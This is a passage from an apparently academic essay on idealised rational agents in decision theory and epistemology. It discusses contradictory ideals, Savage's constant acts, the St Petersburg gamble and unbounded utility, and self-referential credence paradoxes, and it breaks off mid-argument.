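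This assumes that the ranking is right. Woods points out that theorists cannot establish that by describing an agent who conforms to it. He imagines a theorist who proposes a law that whenever one party to an argument asserts something, the other party begs the question. People often don't, so the theorist stipulates an ideal arguer who always does. The law is true of the ideal arguer by definition, but this gives nobody a reason to commit the fallacy. Woods uses the term "bootstrapping problem" for the difficulty of justifying an ideal without assuming its laws.

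Beck and Jahn tentatively favour a view of normative models that avoids this problem. On their view, a model captures a pattern in judgements we already have good reason to make, and extends it to cases where we are unsure. For instance, researchers have asked people to rank medical treatments, some giving a certain number of extra years of life and others carrying a risk of immediate death. The researchers used the answers to fit a model of how each person actually chose, then derived an expected-utility model of how that person should have chosen. On Beck and Jahn's view, the derived model deserves attention only if it fits judgements that are justified independently of it.

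A consistent ideal can be the correct standard even if following it only part of the way may turn out badly, as Morton (2005) warns in *Realistic Decision Theory*. A contradictory ideal has a more serious problem, because setting aside human limitations makes more things possible but cannot make a contradiction possible. *Why Ideal Epistemology?* respects this limit when it rejects the norm of believing every truth.

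### Different models for different purposes

Thorstad's *Idealization in epistemology* reviews a 2023 book in which the philosopher Daniel Greco defends idealisation more broadly. Greco contrasts ambitious modellers, who want a single accurate theory of their subject, with modest modellers, who accept a patchwork of partial models. He recommends modesty. All models are idealised, so a critic who only points out an idealisation tells the modeller nothing new. The critic has to offer a better model, and removing an idealisation does not always produce one. Greco notes, for example, that by at least one measure a player's state of mind is more complex if common knowledge stops at some finite level than if it continues for ever.

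One of Greco's examples comes from David Lewis, who once believed that Nassau Street ran east to west, that the nearby railway ran north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. The usual explanation is that Lewis's mind was divided into fragments, each consistent by itself. Greco would instead attribute a single consistent set of beliefs to Lewis, but which set would depend on what we want to explain. If Lewis treats Nassau Street as leading east, we attribute the first belief to him, and if he treats the railway as leading north, we attribute the second.

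Greco thus allows two models of the same person to contradict each other, but keeps each model consistent. A defender of a contradictory ideal could do the same by dividing the ideal into consistent parts and using each for a different purpose. This exemption is partial, because no single ideal agent would then satisfy every assumption. The defender would also have no general rule for choosing between the parts, since Greco thinks modellers must rely on good judgement.

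Thorstad accepts much of Greco's advice about method but doubts that it supports Greco's further claims. If there is a fact about what Lewis believed, we should hope for a better account of it than a pair of inconsistent descriptions. Many philosophers also think that people ought to have coherent attitudes. If there is no fact about whether someone's attitudes are coherent, it is hard to see how we could criticise them for being incoherent. Greco can still say that a model helps a person to deliberate, even if nothing in their mind corresponds to it, so his view is easier to defend for giving advice than for judging others.

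Thorstad also thinks Greco is too quick to claim that models with credences can do everything models with plain beliefs can. For example, people monitor their own memories differently from other people's, and psychologists have explained this difference by feelings of confidence that are not beliefs of any kind. Thorstad suggests that a modest modeller should expect credences to work well in some areas and badly in others.

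### Why a contradiction spreads

The main argument against exempting contradictory assumptions is that anything follows from them. Suppose that an agent faces the offer involving its own program, and that the assumptions about it imply both that it takes the certain 1/2 and that it doesn't. We can then prove an absurd conclusion about the wine grower:

1. The agent takes the certain 1/2.
2. The agent does not take the certain 1/2.
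3. Either the agent takes the certain 1/2 or the grower ought to burn her vines. (This follows from 1, because an "or" statement is true if one side of it is.)
4. The grower ought to burn her vines. (This follows from 2 and 3.)

Any other claim could replace the one about the vines, so a theorist who accepts the assumptions and uses ordinary logic is as entitled to the absurd conclusions as to the sensible ones. To exempt the assumptions from the objection, the theorist has to say which inferences are allowed.

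Real people often believe contradictory things without coming to such absurd conclusions. Sorensen (2004) gives an example in *Paradoxes of Rationality*, a survey in *The Oxford Handbook of Rationality* (Mele and Rawling, 2004). He recalls describing the plot of the film *Jaws* while believing that the shark killed a woman on 1 July and then, shortly afterwards, a boy on 29 June. When someone pointed out the contradiction, he withdrew his beliefs about the dates. Until then, he had avoided absurd conclusions because, unlike a logically omniscient agent, he had not drawn every conclusion that followed from his beliefs.

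Theorists cannot avoid the objection by supposing the assumptions without believing them. Mathematicians often suppose things they do not believe, but they still take a supposition to be refuted when it leads to a contradiction. A more radical option is to change the logic. Some logicians reject the fourth step, and with it the principle that we may infer one side of an "or" statement when the other is false. But decision theorists rely on that principle whenever they reason that the grower will either pick or wait, that she won't pick, and that she will therefore wait. They would have to check which of their theorems they could still prove without it.

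A better reply is to keep ordinary logic but restrict where each assumption may be used. The early calculus worked in this way. To find the slope of the curve x², mathematicians took a small step h along it and calculated

((x + h)² − x²) / h = 2x + h

To find the slope of the curve y = x², early users of calculus divided by h, a small change in x, which required assuming that h was not zero. Then they set h to zero and got the correct slope, 2x. Someone who used both assumptions together could prove that 1 equals 2, since 1 × h equals 2 × h if h is zero, and dividing by h leaves 1 = 2. Mathematicians avoided this by using one assumption at a time. In 2004 the logicians Bryson Brown and Graham Priest made this practice into a precise method that divides the assumptions into consistent groups and specifies which results may pass from one group to another.

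The key that Roussos describes could do the same for the ideal agent. It might allow a theorist to use logical omniscience to work out the value of a bet on a digit of π, but not to work out what the agent knows about its own choice. This restriction would be ad hoc unless it had some justification besides blocking the contradiction. Mathematicians eventually found such a justification for calculus. The slope over a finite step h is 2x + h, which gets as close as we like to 2x as h shrinks, so they could do without the contradictory h.

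A theorist with no such series of consistent cases would have to rely on judgements about what is rational. These work well enough for ordinary bets but are least secure in the puzzling cases where the contradictions arise. Sorensen gives an example of how far experts can differ. A student argues that a surprise test next week is impossible, because a test on the last day would not be a surprise, which rules out that day, then the day before it, and so on back to the first. Almost all philosophers think this reasoning fails, even for agents as idealised as those in economics, yet most economists accept similar backward reasoning about repeated games. The two groups could hardly agree on which inferences an ideal agent would make. Restricting the inferences may therefore protect results that nobody doubted, while leaving open what an ideal agent should do in the cases that produce contradictions.

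### Ranking people by an impossible standard

A further argument applies only to the ideal as a standard. A philosopher who says that one person is more rational than another may mean that the first is closer to the ideal. But if the ideal agent is contradictory, there is no state for real people to be near or far from. We can compare tabletops for flatness because we know what a perfectly flat one would be like. We can't measure whether an octagon or a square with rounded corners is closer to a round square, because there is no such shape. The answer depends on how much we care about roundness and how much about squareness.

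This doesn't follow merely from the absence of a best state. Sorensen describes a puzzle by the philosopher John Pollock, in which an immortal person owns a bottle of wine that improves for ever. There is no best time to drink it, because waiting longer would always be better. But drinking it in ten years is better than drinking it today, so we can rank the choices without measuring their distance from a perfect one. The ranking requires a consistent order. Contradictory requirements create a problem because they may favour different choices.

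The defender can reply by treating them as separate ideals. Kratzer's account, as *Why Ideal Epistemology?* presents it, allows for this. One possibility is at least as good as another if it satisfies every ideal that the other satisfies. In the offer involving the agent's own program, there are three requirements: to know every logical truth, to choose an option that is best given what one knows, and not to randomise. No agent can satisfy all three, but each pair is possible:

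| Requirement that the agent gives up | How it can satisfy the other two |
|---|---|
| Not to randomise | It tosses a coin, as its program also does in the test run. Both options are then worth 1/2 on average, so neither is better. |
| To know every logical truth | It has a credence of 1/2 that its program picks the certain 1/2. Both options are again worth 1/2 to it. |
| To choose an option that is best given what it knows | It takes the certain 1/2, knowing that the other option would have paid 1. |

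Each of these agents satisfies two of the requirements, and is better than an agent that satisfies only one of those two. A defender can therefore use an impossible standard to rank some agents. But the defender would also have to say how much each requirement matters in order to rank these three against each other, or to compare an agent that satisfies only the requirement to know every logical truth with one that satisfies both of the others.

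Separating the ideals also weakens them, because they no longer hold without exception. On Kratzer's account, an agent ought to do something only if it does it in all the best possibilities. The agent facing this offer lacks logical omniscience in one of them, so we can no longer say that it ought to be logically omniscient. It ought only to satisfy any two of the three requirements.

Some apparent conflicts disappear in a better model. In another of Sorensen's puzzles, an author apologises in the preface for the errors her book is bound to contain. She believes every claim in the book but also that at least one of them is false, so her beliefs cannot all be true. If the book makes 300 independent claims and each has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that it contains an error is about 95%. She seems to have good evidence for all her beliefs, and so to face a choice between following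 her evidence and being consistent. But she could instead have a credence of 0.99 in each claim and 0.95 in there being an error, and these credences are coherent. This supports Greco's preference for credences, although it does not remove the conflict for someone who reasons with plain beliefs, as Thorstad thinks many people may.

Other conflicts may be permanent. *A Paradox of Rejection* argues that some cognitive shortfall is unavoidable even for ideal agents, and that nothing disastrous follows from accepting this. If so, an ideal agent does as well as possible, which may be less than everything rationality requires. This is a reasonable way to keep the word "ideal", but it concedes the consistency objection to the original assumptions, since no agent satisfies them all.

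## Impossible acts and infinite stakes in expected utility theory

Savage's derivation of credences and utilities from preferences works only if the agent has a great many preferences, including some about impossible acts. A different contradiction can arise in Savage's theory and others when there is no limit to how good an outcome can be.

### Acts with the same result in every state

In Savage's theory, an act is a function that assigns a consequence to every state of the world. *On rereading Savage* (2021) states the theorem that an agent's preferences among acts satisfy seven postulates if and only if they agree with expected utility for a unique probability measure and a bounded utility function.

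One of Savage's own examples, which Gaifman and Liu (2015), in *Context-Dependent Utilities*, discuss in detail, is about an omelette. John's wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl and left him to finish the job. There is a sixth egg, which may be rotten, and he can do three things with it:

| Act | If the egg is good | If the egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, five good eggs wasted |
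| Break it into a saucer first | Six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelette |

Savage counts every function from states to consequences as an act, which *Great Expectations. Part I* calls a rather strong assumption, though one his theorem needs. With two states and six consequences, there are 36 functions, and John can perform only three of them. Six of the 36 are constant acts, which yield the same consequence in both states. One of these gives John a good six-egg omelette even if the sixth egg is rotten.

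This is harmless as mathematics, since a function can pair any state with any consequence, but it leads to a contradiction when we take the function to describe something that could happen. An omelette made from six good eggs cannot exist in a state where one of those eggs is rotten. John might imagine a miracle, but Gaifman and Liu (2017) point out in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* that he would also have to take it seriously enough to rank it alongside his real options.

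Describing consequences more vaguely can make constant acts possible, but the value of a consequence may then vary between states, which the theory does not allow. In another of Savage's examples, a woman going on a picnic can afford either a tennis racket or a bathing suit. She could own a racket wherever the picnic takes place, so "owning a racket" could be the result of a constant act. But a racket is worth more to her near a tennis court than by a lake. Savage therefore describes the consequences more fully, such as a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a beach with a new racket while the friends swim. These descriptions fix the value but rule out some states, so a constant act would have to give her a refreshing swim even while she sat on the beach watching.

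Replacing each consequence with a sum of money of equal value doesn't help much either. Gaifman and Liu object that the attraction of Savage's theory is that it can evaluate things other than money. The theorist would also have to know what a six-egg omelette is worth to John before applying the theory that is supposed to determine this.

### What the proof uses constant acts for

One of the three uses of constant acts in Savage's proof is to rank consequences. *Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals* (2013) explains that an agent prefers one consequence to another if they prefer the constant act that yields the first to the constant act that yields the second.

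An agent's preferences also reveal his credences. Suppose that John prefers a café breakfast to no breakfast, and that he can have either one whether the egg is good or bad. If he would rather bet on the egg being good than on a coin landing heads, with the café breakfast as the prize and no breakfast if he loses, he must think a good egg is more likely than heads. Enough comparisons of this kind fix a number for each of his credences. Two constant acts are enough for this part of the proof.

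Finally, Savage uses constant acts to measure utilities. To find the utility of a six-egg omelette, he compares having it for certain with gambles between a better and a worse consequence. "For certain" means in every state, so this part of the proof needs a constant act for each consequence. Savage never lists this requirement as a postulate. The economist Peter Fishburn noticed in 1970 that the proof depended on it. He observed that different states may allow entirely different consequences, and he knew of no system of axioms that avoided the problem.

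### Gaifman and Liu's theory

Gaifman and Liu keep two constant acts and drop the rest. They measure the utility of a consequence only in states where it can occur.

Let no breakfast have utility 0 and the café breakfast utility 1, and suppose that John's credence in the egg's being good is 0.8. We ask him to compare two acts:

- He gets the six-egg omelette if the egg is good, and no breakfast if it is rotten.
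- He gets the café breakfast if the egg is good and a fair coin lands heads, and no breakfast otherwise.

If he finds the two acts equally good, the first has an expected utility of 0.4, because the second gives him a 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 chance of the café breakfast. The omelette's utility is therefore 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, and nobody has to imagine a six-egg omelette with a rotten egg in it to work this out.

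Gaifman and Liu use this method to assign a utility to every feasible consequence, meaning one that some act yields with a probability above zero. They prove that the agent's preferences follow expected utility for all simple acts (acts with finitely many possible consequences).

Gaifman and Liu also remove the assumption, required by Savage's proof, that any infinite list of events can be combined into one event. This assumption implies that there are at least as many events as real numbers. Without it, Gaifman and Liu can build suitable models from finite ones by repeatedly dividing the states into finer states. In some of these models no event has a credence of exactly 1/2, but utilities can still be measured because there are events with credences as close as we like to any given value.

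### Whether this is a successful de-idealisation

Savage's assumption is contradictory in any problem where some state rules out some consequence. Gaifman and Liu replace it with a consistent assumption, under which simple acts still obey expected utility exactly, as they do in Savage's theory.

The new agent is still far from realistic. Gaifman and Liu say that it has unlimited powers of deduction and that they have made it more realistic only in what it must conceive. It must still rank some acts that nobody could perform, such as breaking the egg into the bowl if it is good and throwing it away if it is rotten. John could do this only by knowing the state of the egg in advance. The act is impossible for him but not contradictory, since a lucky guess would have the same result.

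The two remaining constant acts also depend on an assumption. None of the six consequences in the omelette problem appears in both columns of the table, so the theorist has to bring in others, such as the café breakfast, and assume their value does not depend on the egg. Suppose a rotten egg would make the kitchen smell, and the café would then be worth twice as much to John. His bets would give the good egg a weight of 0.8 × 1 and the rotten one a weight of 0.2 × 2. Inferring his credence in a good egg from these weights would give 0.8 / 1.2, or about 0.67, although his actual credence is 0.8.

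Neth (2023), in *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*, relaxes the theory further. He derives credences from acts with two outcomes, a better one if some event happens and a worse one if it doesn't. He doesn't assume that the agent maximises expected utility or can compare most of its options. An agent that distinguishes only "good" from "bad" could have precise credences on this account. But Neth's theorem measures only credences, whereas Gaifman and Liu's also measures utilities.

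A more radical alternative is to stop separating consequences from states. *Subjective naturalism in decision theory* criticises Savage's theory for requiring an agent to rank acts it considers impossible, such as making a coin flip determine whether there is a nuclear attack. The paper favours a theory by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker in which acts, states and outcomes are all propositions. However, Neth notes that Jeffrey's axioms do not determine a unique set of credences.

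Preferences among so many acts would also be difficult to observe. Gilboa, Minardi and colleagues argue in *States and Eventualities* that Savage's states are "eventualities", which theorists implicitly assume to be independent of the process of observing preferences. A state that resolved all uncertainty would also settle which choices an experimenter offered the agent. Gilboa and colleagues conclude that observed choices can define or measure beliefs only within limits. These limits also apply to Gaifman and Liu's theory if we treat it as a method of measurement.

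The main limitation of Gaifman and Liu's theory is that it does not cover acts with infinitely many possible consequences. Savage considered an argument that such acts have no practical importance. If a human life is always shorter than a thousand years, for example, it can have only about 3 × 10¹⁶ lengths, measured to the nearest microsecond. But he rejected the argument because the same reasoning would imply that applied mathematics does not need infinite sets. Gaifman and Liu reply that Savage's theory is a philosophical account of credence, not applied mathematics, and that people only choose between finitely many options. Their restriction is reasonable for a theory of human decisions, but a philosopher who wants to know what rationality requires in every possible situation will still ask about infinite gambles.

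### The St Petersburg gamble

The most famous of these gambles is in a paper Daniel Bernoulli published in 1738. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first head comes on toss n, which has probability 1/2ⁿ, the player wins 2ⁿ dollars. The expected winnings are infinite (1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + ... = 1 + 1 + 1 + ...), yet few people would pay much to play.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, Bernoulli answered that we should add up utilities instead of dollars, and that an extra dollar is worth less to someone who already has many. If utility is the logarithm of the amount won, the gamble is worth the same as $4 for certain. But larger prizes bring the problem back. With prizes of $4, $16, $256, $65,536 and so on, the logarithms to base 2 are 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Whenever utility has no upper bound, we can choose prizes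 with utilities of at least 2ⁿ. From here on, the prizes are amounts of utility.

Suppose the game ends after N tosses, and the player wins nothing if no head has come up. The gamble then has N possible prizes, each adding 1 to the expected utility, so it is worth N. These shortened gambles are consistent, but their values grow without limit as N increases. The full gamble is better than all of them, because the player never wins less and sometimes wins more.

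Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane show that any coherent price for the full gamble must be infinite. But Russell and Isaacs (2020) argue in *Infinite Prospects* that no outcome could be worth exactly as much as the gamble. Any outcome worth a finite amount is worse than the gamble, and any outcome better than every finite prize is better than the gamble, because the gamble always pays a finite prize.

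### Two gambles that are each better than the other

Having no exact value is awkward, but it isn't a contradiction. The contradiction comes from comparing two independent St Petersburg gambles, X and Y, with the help of a sure-thing principle. The principle says that if an agent prefers one option to another given each of several events, exactly one of which must happen, it prefers that option outright. Savage's theory includes this principle for finitely many events. Russell and Isaacs consider a version that also applies to an infinite list of events, one for each whole number. It leads to a contradiction in four steps:

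1. Suppose X has paid 2ⁿ. Since Y is independent of X, it is still a full St Petersburg gamble, and so better than 2ⁿ for certain.
2. This is true for every n, so the agent prefers Y to X given every result of X. By the infinite principle, it prefers Y to X.
3. By the same reasoning with the gambles exchanged, it prefers X to Y given every result of Y, and therefore prefers X to Y.
4. No one can strictly prefer each of two things to the other.

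The agent prefers Y in the first step because Y's rare prizes are so large, not because Y will probably pay more. If X has paid 16, Y has a 7/8 chance of paying less and only a 1/16 chance of paying more.

In the shortened gambles the conflict disappears. If both last at most ten rounds, each is worth 10. An agent who learns that X has paid 8 will want Y instead, but one who learns that X has paid 16 will keep X. The table gives the chance that X's result will make the agent want Y:

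| Maximum number of rounds | Expected utility | Chance that the agent will want Y |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 87.6% |
| 100 | 100 | 98.4% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 99.8% |
| No maximum | No finite value | 100% |

As long as the game has a maximum, however high, some results would make the agent keep X. Those results become rarer as the maximum rises, and in the full game there are none.

### The cost of each way out

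One solution is an upper bound on utility, which Savage's seven postulates imply. If no prize can be worth more than 2²⁰, or about a million, the St Petersburg gamble is worth 21. An agent who learned that X had paid 32 would keep it, so the contradiction would not arise.

A bound on utility makes very large goods count for surprisingly little. Suppose that no outcome can be worth more than 1,000,000 and that a dollar is worth 1. An agent must then refuse to pay a dollar for any chance below one in a million, even a chance of living for a trillion years. Russell and Isaacs cite a case in which Methuselah would give up a dollar for any chance of a longer life, however small, provided that life was long enough. His preferences seem coherent, but they require unbounded utility. The philosopher Vann McGee objected that, if utility is bounded, there must be some future date for which one should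 give up a thousand years of bliss starting on that date in exchange for a chocolate bar today. His objection assumes that the bar would add the same utility whatever the future held.

Many people find it absurd to pay a great deal for a tiny chance of an enormous prize. Russell and Isaacs distrust this intuition because people judge large numbers badly. In one experiment, people offered no more to save 20,000 birds than to save 2,000. They also don't accept a bound on utility merely because it simplifies the mathematics. This seems right if the aim is to state a standard of rationality. The problem matters less to an economist describing behaviour, since no casino could pay unlimited prizes.

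The infinite sure-thing principle doesn't require a bound on ordinary utility. Russell (2020) proves that preferences satisfying a closely related principle can be represented by sequences of bounded numbers, compared in order like the letters of words in a dictionary. For example, a girl might always prefer the option with the higher chance of a trip to the aquarium, and consider the chance of a trip to the park only to break ties. The aquarium is then infinitely better than the park, without contradiction. But the principle excludes an endless series of prizes each at least twice as good as the last, so Methuselah's preferences remain irrational unless some finite lifespan is infinitely better than a dollar.

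Another option is to keep unbounded utility and apply the sure-thing principle only to finitely many events. Russell and Isaacs illustrate the consequence with Lin, who values each extra dollar equally and owns a ticket for a St Petersburg gamble. A stranger offers to swap it for a ticket to an independent gamble of the same kind and to add $100. Travelling to make the swap costs $50, so Lin sets out expecting to be $50 better off. On arrival she learns that the stranger's ticket has won $16. The swap would now give her $116, but she values her own ticket above any definite sum, so she goes home. She would have done the same whatever the stranger's ticket had won, so she was certain to end up with her original ticket and $50 less than if she had stayed at home.

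An agent like Lin may also pay to avoid information, or reject the advice of someone who shares her values and knows more than she does. Defenders of the finite principle often argue for it by pointing out that agents who violate it have these same problems, so the defenders need a reason to dismiss the problems in infinite cases. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne offered two. The first is that when an agent has infinitely many strategies, every strategy may be worse than some other, so choosing a bad one is no fault. But Lin could have stayed at home, and no strategy was sure to do better than that. The second is that Lin cannot control what her later self will do. Russell and Isaacs reply that this would excuse violations of the finite principle too.

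*Utility need not be bounded* revises Savage's axioms so that they still hold in all his models but also allow unbounded utility. Any such revision must either exclude some of the gambles and preferences that produce the contradiction or do without the infinite principle.

Many theorists doubt that a rational agent can compare everything, but allowing incomplete preferences does not by itself solve the problem. Neth quotes the economist Robert Aumann, who in 1962 called completeness perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory. If Lin had no preference between her own ticket and the stranger's ticket plus $50, she would not be obliged to set out. But the four-step argument never assumes that the agent can compare X with Y. It derives both preferences from comparisons between a gamble and a fixed prize, so it fails only if there is some prize that the agent cannot rank below the full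 gamble. For any fixed prize, however, a long enough shortened gamble is better, and the full gamble is at least as good as the shortened one in every case and better in some. The agent would therefore have to give up dominance, transitivity or expected utility for finite gambles, as well as completeness. The alternative is to have no preferences at all about infinite gambles, which is in effect Gaifman and Liu's policy.

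Russell and Isaacs find the case for the infinite principle strong and Methuselah's preferences reasonable, and say they don't know what to think. For someone who accepts the finite principle because of cases like Lin's, bounding utility seems the most consistent choice. But a bound on utility is a substantial claim about what is worth caring about, and the only support for it here is that it prevents bad sequences of choices.

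### What the finite gambles settle

Unbounded utility is not contradictory by itself. An agent can have it consistently if it only compares gambles with finitely many prizes. The contradiction also requires infinite gambles and the infinite principle. Similar cases are consistent, including the shortened gambles and agents with very high bounds on utility. The St Petersburg gamble is worth N when the game is shortened to N rounds, and k + 1 to an agent whose utility cannot exceed 2ᵏ. Both values grow without limit as N and k increase, so a theorist has no limit property to use instead of the impossible agent.

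The comparison between X and Y does have a limit if we shorten both games equally, because the agent is then indifferent between them at every length. But if Y always lasts twice as many rounds as X, Y is better by N, which grows without bound. As with the capsules and ellipsoids, the answer depends on how we take the limit. Equal lengths may seem natural because X and Y are the same kind of gamble, but that reason comes from the symmetry of the full gambles, not from the series.

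### Constraints that leave no preferences

A consistent set of ideal constraints may still leave an agent with little basis for choosing. Alexander (2012), in *Why the angels cannot choose*, proves that under one arguably natural set of constraints, an ideally rational agent must be indifferent among entire families of goods. He takes this to show that idealisation has an upper limit, beyond which the concept of choice weakens.

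Indifference is not a contradiction, so Alexander's result is closer to Hooker's charge that an idealisation can remove structure essential to a theory. Ordinary people are a more realistic case, and they do have preferences among goods, but this gives no reason to expect that their preferences would fade as they became more rational. To show that, a defender of the ideal would have to weaken the constraints gradually and find that the agent's preferences grew stronger as they did so. If the preferences returned all at once, we could infer nothing from complete indifference about agents who were only nearly ideal.

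Alexander also warns against saying what "an ideal rational agent" would choose without specifying the idealising assumptions. In the St Petersburg gamble, for example, an agent whose utility cannot exceed 2²⁰ would give up at most 21 units of utility to play, while an agent with unbounded utility would give up any finite amount.

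## Ideal agents with beliefs about their own beliefs

Like infinite gambles, a single claim about an agent's own credences can lead to a contradiction in the theory of ideal agents. *Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore 2016) adapts an example from Hilary Greaves. Alice is up for promotion, but her boss is insecure and promotes only people who lack confidence. Alice can't hide her confidence, so she will get the promotion if and only if her credence that she will get it is below 0.5.

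Suppose that Alice knows this, that her credences are coherent, and that she has perfect introspection, which means she is certain of what her credences are. If her credence in the promotion is 0.5 or more, she is certain that it is, and therefore certain that she won't be promoted, so her credence should be 0. If it is below 0.5, she is certain of that too, and therefore certain that she will be promoted, so her credence should be 1. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so she can't have any credence in the promotion under these assumptions.

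Michael Caie derived this result in 2013 from a sentence L, "My credence in L is below 0.5". Campbell-Moore argues that we can't easily exclude sentences like L. Any language that includes basic arithmetic and can express general claims about the probabilities of its own sentences, such as "all tautologies have probability 1", contains them. They can also arise by accident. For example, a candidate for prime minister might say that he has little confidence in anything the next prime minister says today. If he then wins, his remark applied to itself.

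Self-reference does not always lead to a contradiction. Campbell-Moore also describes a yoga student who can do a handstand if and only if her credence that she can is at least 0.5. She would be right with a credence of either 1 or 0.

The contradiction doesn't depend on 0.5 either. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) derives one from the sentence "This sentence does not have probability 1", using very weak axioms and the principle that an agent who is certain of something is certain of being certain of it. An agent who was certain of the sentence would be certain of being certain of it, and therefore certain that it was false. So the agent is not certain of the sentence. But that is what the sentence says, so it has been proved, and the axioms require the agent to be certain of whatever they can prove. Because the proof uses the introspection principle, the agent must be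 certain of that principle as well as conform to it.

### Whether incoherent credences can be more accurate

Caie suggested that a rational agent might have to be incoherent, because incoherent credences in L and its negation can be more accurate than coherent ones. Suppose we measure the error of a credence by squaring its distance from 1 if the claim is true, or from 0 if it is false. A simple calculation gives these totals:

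| Credence in L | Credence in not-L | L is then | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | False | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | False | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | True | 1.125 |
| 0 | 1 | True | 2 |

The best coherent pair is 0.5 and 0.5, with a total error of 0.5. The incoherent pair of 0.5 and 1 has a total error of 0.25, lower than any other pair.

This seems to conflict with James Joyce's well-known 1998 argument for coherence, which rests on the fact that for any incoherent credences, there are coherent ones that are more accurate whatever the facts are. For example, credences of 0.5 and 1 have an error of 0.25 if L is false and 1.25 if L is true, while the coherent pair of 0.25 and 0.75 has errors of 0.125 and 1.125. But an agent who switched to the coherent pair would make L true, and its error would rise from 0.25 to 1.125. Caie therefore proposes scoring credences only in the situation they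 would bring about.

Campbell-Moore shows that this rule has strange consequences. It can require agents to have negative credences, or different credences in logically equivalent claims, and what it requires depends on how we measure error. It can also require poor introspection. For example, an agent with credences of 0.5 in L and 1 in not-L is certain that its credence in L is at least 0.5, but also has a credence of 0.5 that it is below 0.5.

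Campbell-Moore suggests instead that agents should judge possible credences by how accurate they expect them to be, given the credences they already have. Caie and Campbell-Moore disagree about whether a credence is like an act, which we can assess by its effects, or a response to how things are. Campbell-Moore's view seems better for a theory of belief, because on Caie's rule someone should believe a claim against all the evidence if doing so would make enough of their other beliefs true. But Campbell-Moore's rule does not give Alice a stable credence. If she starts at 0.5 or above, 0 looks most accurate to her, and once she has moved to 0, 1 looks most accurate.

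### Unreliable introspection and blurred introspection

Nobody has perfect introspection, so it is natural to replace that assumption with a more realistic one. Whether this removes the contradiction depends on what kind of introspective errors the agent makes.

Suppose Alice's introspection is right with probability 1 − e about which side of 0.5 her credence in the promotion lies on, and her confidence matches that reliability. If her credence in the promotion is at least 0.5, she has credence e that it is lower, so her credence in the promotion must be e. If it is below 0.5, it must be 1 − e. Neither is possible when e is less than 0.5. For example, when e is 0.4, a credence of at least 0.5 would have to equal 0.4, and a credence below 0.5 would have to equal 0.6. Schechter points out in *A Liar-Like Paradox for Rational Reflection Principles* that Caie's paradox needs only enough introspection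 for the agent to be more than 0.5 confident of the correct side.

Now suppose that Alice's introspection is merely blurred. She knows which side of the boss's threshold her credence is on when it is far from the threshold, but becomes less sure as it gets closer. Let the threshold be 0.8 instead of 0.5, and let her confidence that she is below it fall steadily from 1, when her credence is 0.8 − w, to 0, when it is 0.8 + w. Her credence x in the promotion must equal her confidence that x is below 0.8:

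x = (0.8 + w − x) / 2w, which gives x = (0.8 + w) / (1 + 2w)

Her credence is 0.75 if w is 0.1, about 0.794 if w is 0.01, and about 0.7994 if w is 0.001. With the original threshold of 0.5, it is 0.5 for every w. The formula is a simple illustration and not a result from the literature, but the same reasoning applies to any continuous blur. As Alice's credence rises from 0 to 1, her confidence that she is below the threshold falls from 1 to 0, so the two must be equal at some point. With unreliable introspection, her confidence jumps at the threshold, and the two may never be equal.

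The kind of imperfection therefore matters more than its size. An agent that is only 51% confident of the truth about which side of 0.5 its credence is on has almost no introspective ability, yet it still faces the contradiction. An agent whose introspection is blurred only within 0.001 of the threshold is nearly perfect and avoids it. As the blur shrinks, the credence approaches 0.8. But an agent with perfect introspection could not have a credence of 0.8, because it would be certain of not being promoted. As with the growing spheres, there is a limit property but no limit system. A theorist can use perfect introspection as shorthand for a very slight blur, provided that the agents' introspection is blurred rather than unreliable.

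Computer scientists have described a reasoner with blurred introspection. *Logical Induction* (2016) sets out a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims and improving them day by day, as if traders were betting against them. For claims of the form "this claim will have a probability below 80% on day n", the probabilities settle so close to 80% that the traders can't tell whether they are above or below it. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) states the general theorem that the reasoner becomes nearly certain whether its probabilities lie between given bounds, except when they are within a small margin of a bound, and that this margin shrinks towards zero.

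Human introspection is probably imperfect in both ways. It is blurred, since nobody can distinguish a credence of 0.499 from one of 0.501. But someone may also sincerely deny being confident when everything she does suggests that she is. Making such mistakes rarer would not remove the contradiction.

### Restating the principles

Logicians have tried to keep as much of both coherence and introspection as possible. Campbell-Moore (2015), in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, reports that Paul Christiano and colleagues proved that coherence is consistent with introspection about open intervals. If the agent's credence in a sentence lies strictly between 0.79 and 0.81, for example, the agent is certain that it lies in that range but need not be certain of its exact value. An odd side effect of their construction is that, for some property, the agent is certain that at least one whole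 number has it but has credence 0 that any of the first n numbers does, however large n is.

Campbell-Moore prefers to restate introspection using the word "true": if it is true that an agent's credence in a claim is at least r, then the agent is certain that this is true. She also adopts a theory of truth based on Saul Kripke's work, in which neither L nor its negation counts as true, so the restated principle no longer produces the contradiction. The theory assigns L a range of probabilities instead of a single value. The drawback, as Campbell-Moore notes in the 2016 work, is that some axioms of probability fail, since "either L or not-L" may no longer have probability 1.

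A third approach keeps the axioms of probability and ordinary logic but gives up a single correct credence. The agent revises its credences in stages, and in one version its credence in a claim at each stage is the proportion of earlier stages at which the claim was true. If the agent starts with a credence of 0 in L, L is true, so the next credence is 1. L is then false, and the credence becomes 1/2. The sequence continues 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on. It approaches 1/2, but L keeps changing between true and false, and no stage can be singled out as the correct one.

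Bowen (2021) argues in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality* that agents should suspend judgement about sentences like L. This recommendation is natural in a theory of plain belief, but a theory that requires a credence in every claim has to explain what suspending judgement would be.

Schechter has found a paradox that none of these weaker forms of introspection can solve, because it doesn't depend on introspection. It starts from the principle that it is never rational to give any credence to a claim of the form "It is raining, and the rational credence in rain is 0". Let S be the sentence "The rational credence in S is 0". The argument has four steps:

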